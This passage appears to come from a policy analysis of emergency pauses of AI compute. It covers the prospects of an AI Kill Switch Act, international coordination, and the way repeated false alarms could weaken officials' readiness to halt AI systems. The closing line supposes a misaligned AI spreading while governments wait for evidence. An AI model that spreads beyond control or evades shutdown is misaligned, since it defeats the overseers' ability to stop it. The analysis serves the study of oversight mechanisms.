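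The incidents have done more to advance work on the means of pausing compute than to make their use more likely. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, as caucus chair on 18 November. In January, he will join the leadership that sets the agenda of a Democratic House. If his bill doesn't pass before then, he will be in a better position to reintroduce it, though President Trump could still veto it.

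White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that policymakers in other countries had mixed reactions to the call. An incident that happened mostly at American companies may not persuade a government elsewhere to switch off its own data centres. Governments are more likely to halt together after a warning if each can examine the evidence itself and has some reason to think its own country is at risk.

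### How many false alarms people would accept

Each unnecessary halt might make officials less willing to order another. Suppose they were certain to act on the first alarm, and each false alarm cut their chance of acting on the next by a fifth. After five false alarms, that chance would be 33 per cent. If each false alarm cut it by a twentieth instead, it would be 77 per cent. The single-signal rule described earlier would produce more than five false alarms for each real one. Requiring any two of three independent signals would reduce that to fewer than one.

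The size of mistaken halts probably matters as much as their number. The suspension of Fable 5, which may have been a false alarm, kept the public from using the model for 18 days. Three months later, more Americans favoured pausing AI development than continuing it, and the leading companies were asking for a slower pace. This limited suspension evidently didn't destroy support for restraint, though nobody polled people on whether they blamed the government for it. A mistaken worldwide pause would hurt far more people, and opponents could cite it for decades.

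Officials could preserve some support for future pauses by publishing the evidence behind each one and admitting when they were wrong. But if a government waits for conclusive evidence to avoid embarrassment, a misaligned AI has more time to spread.
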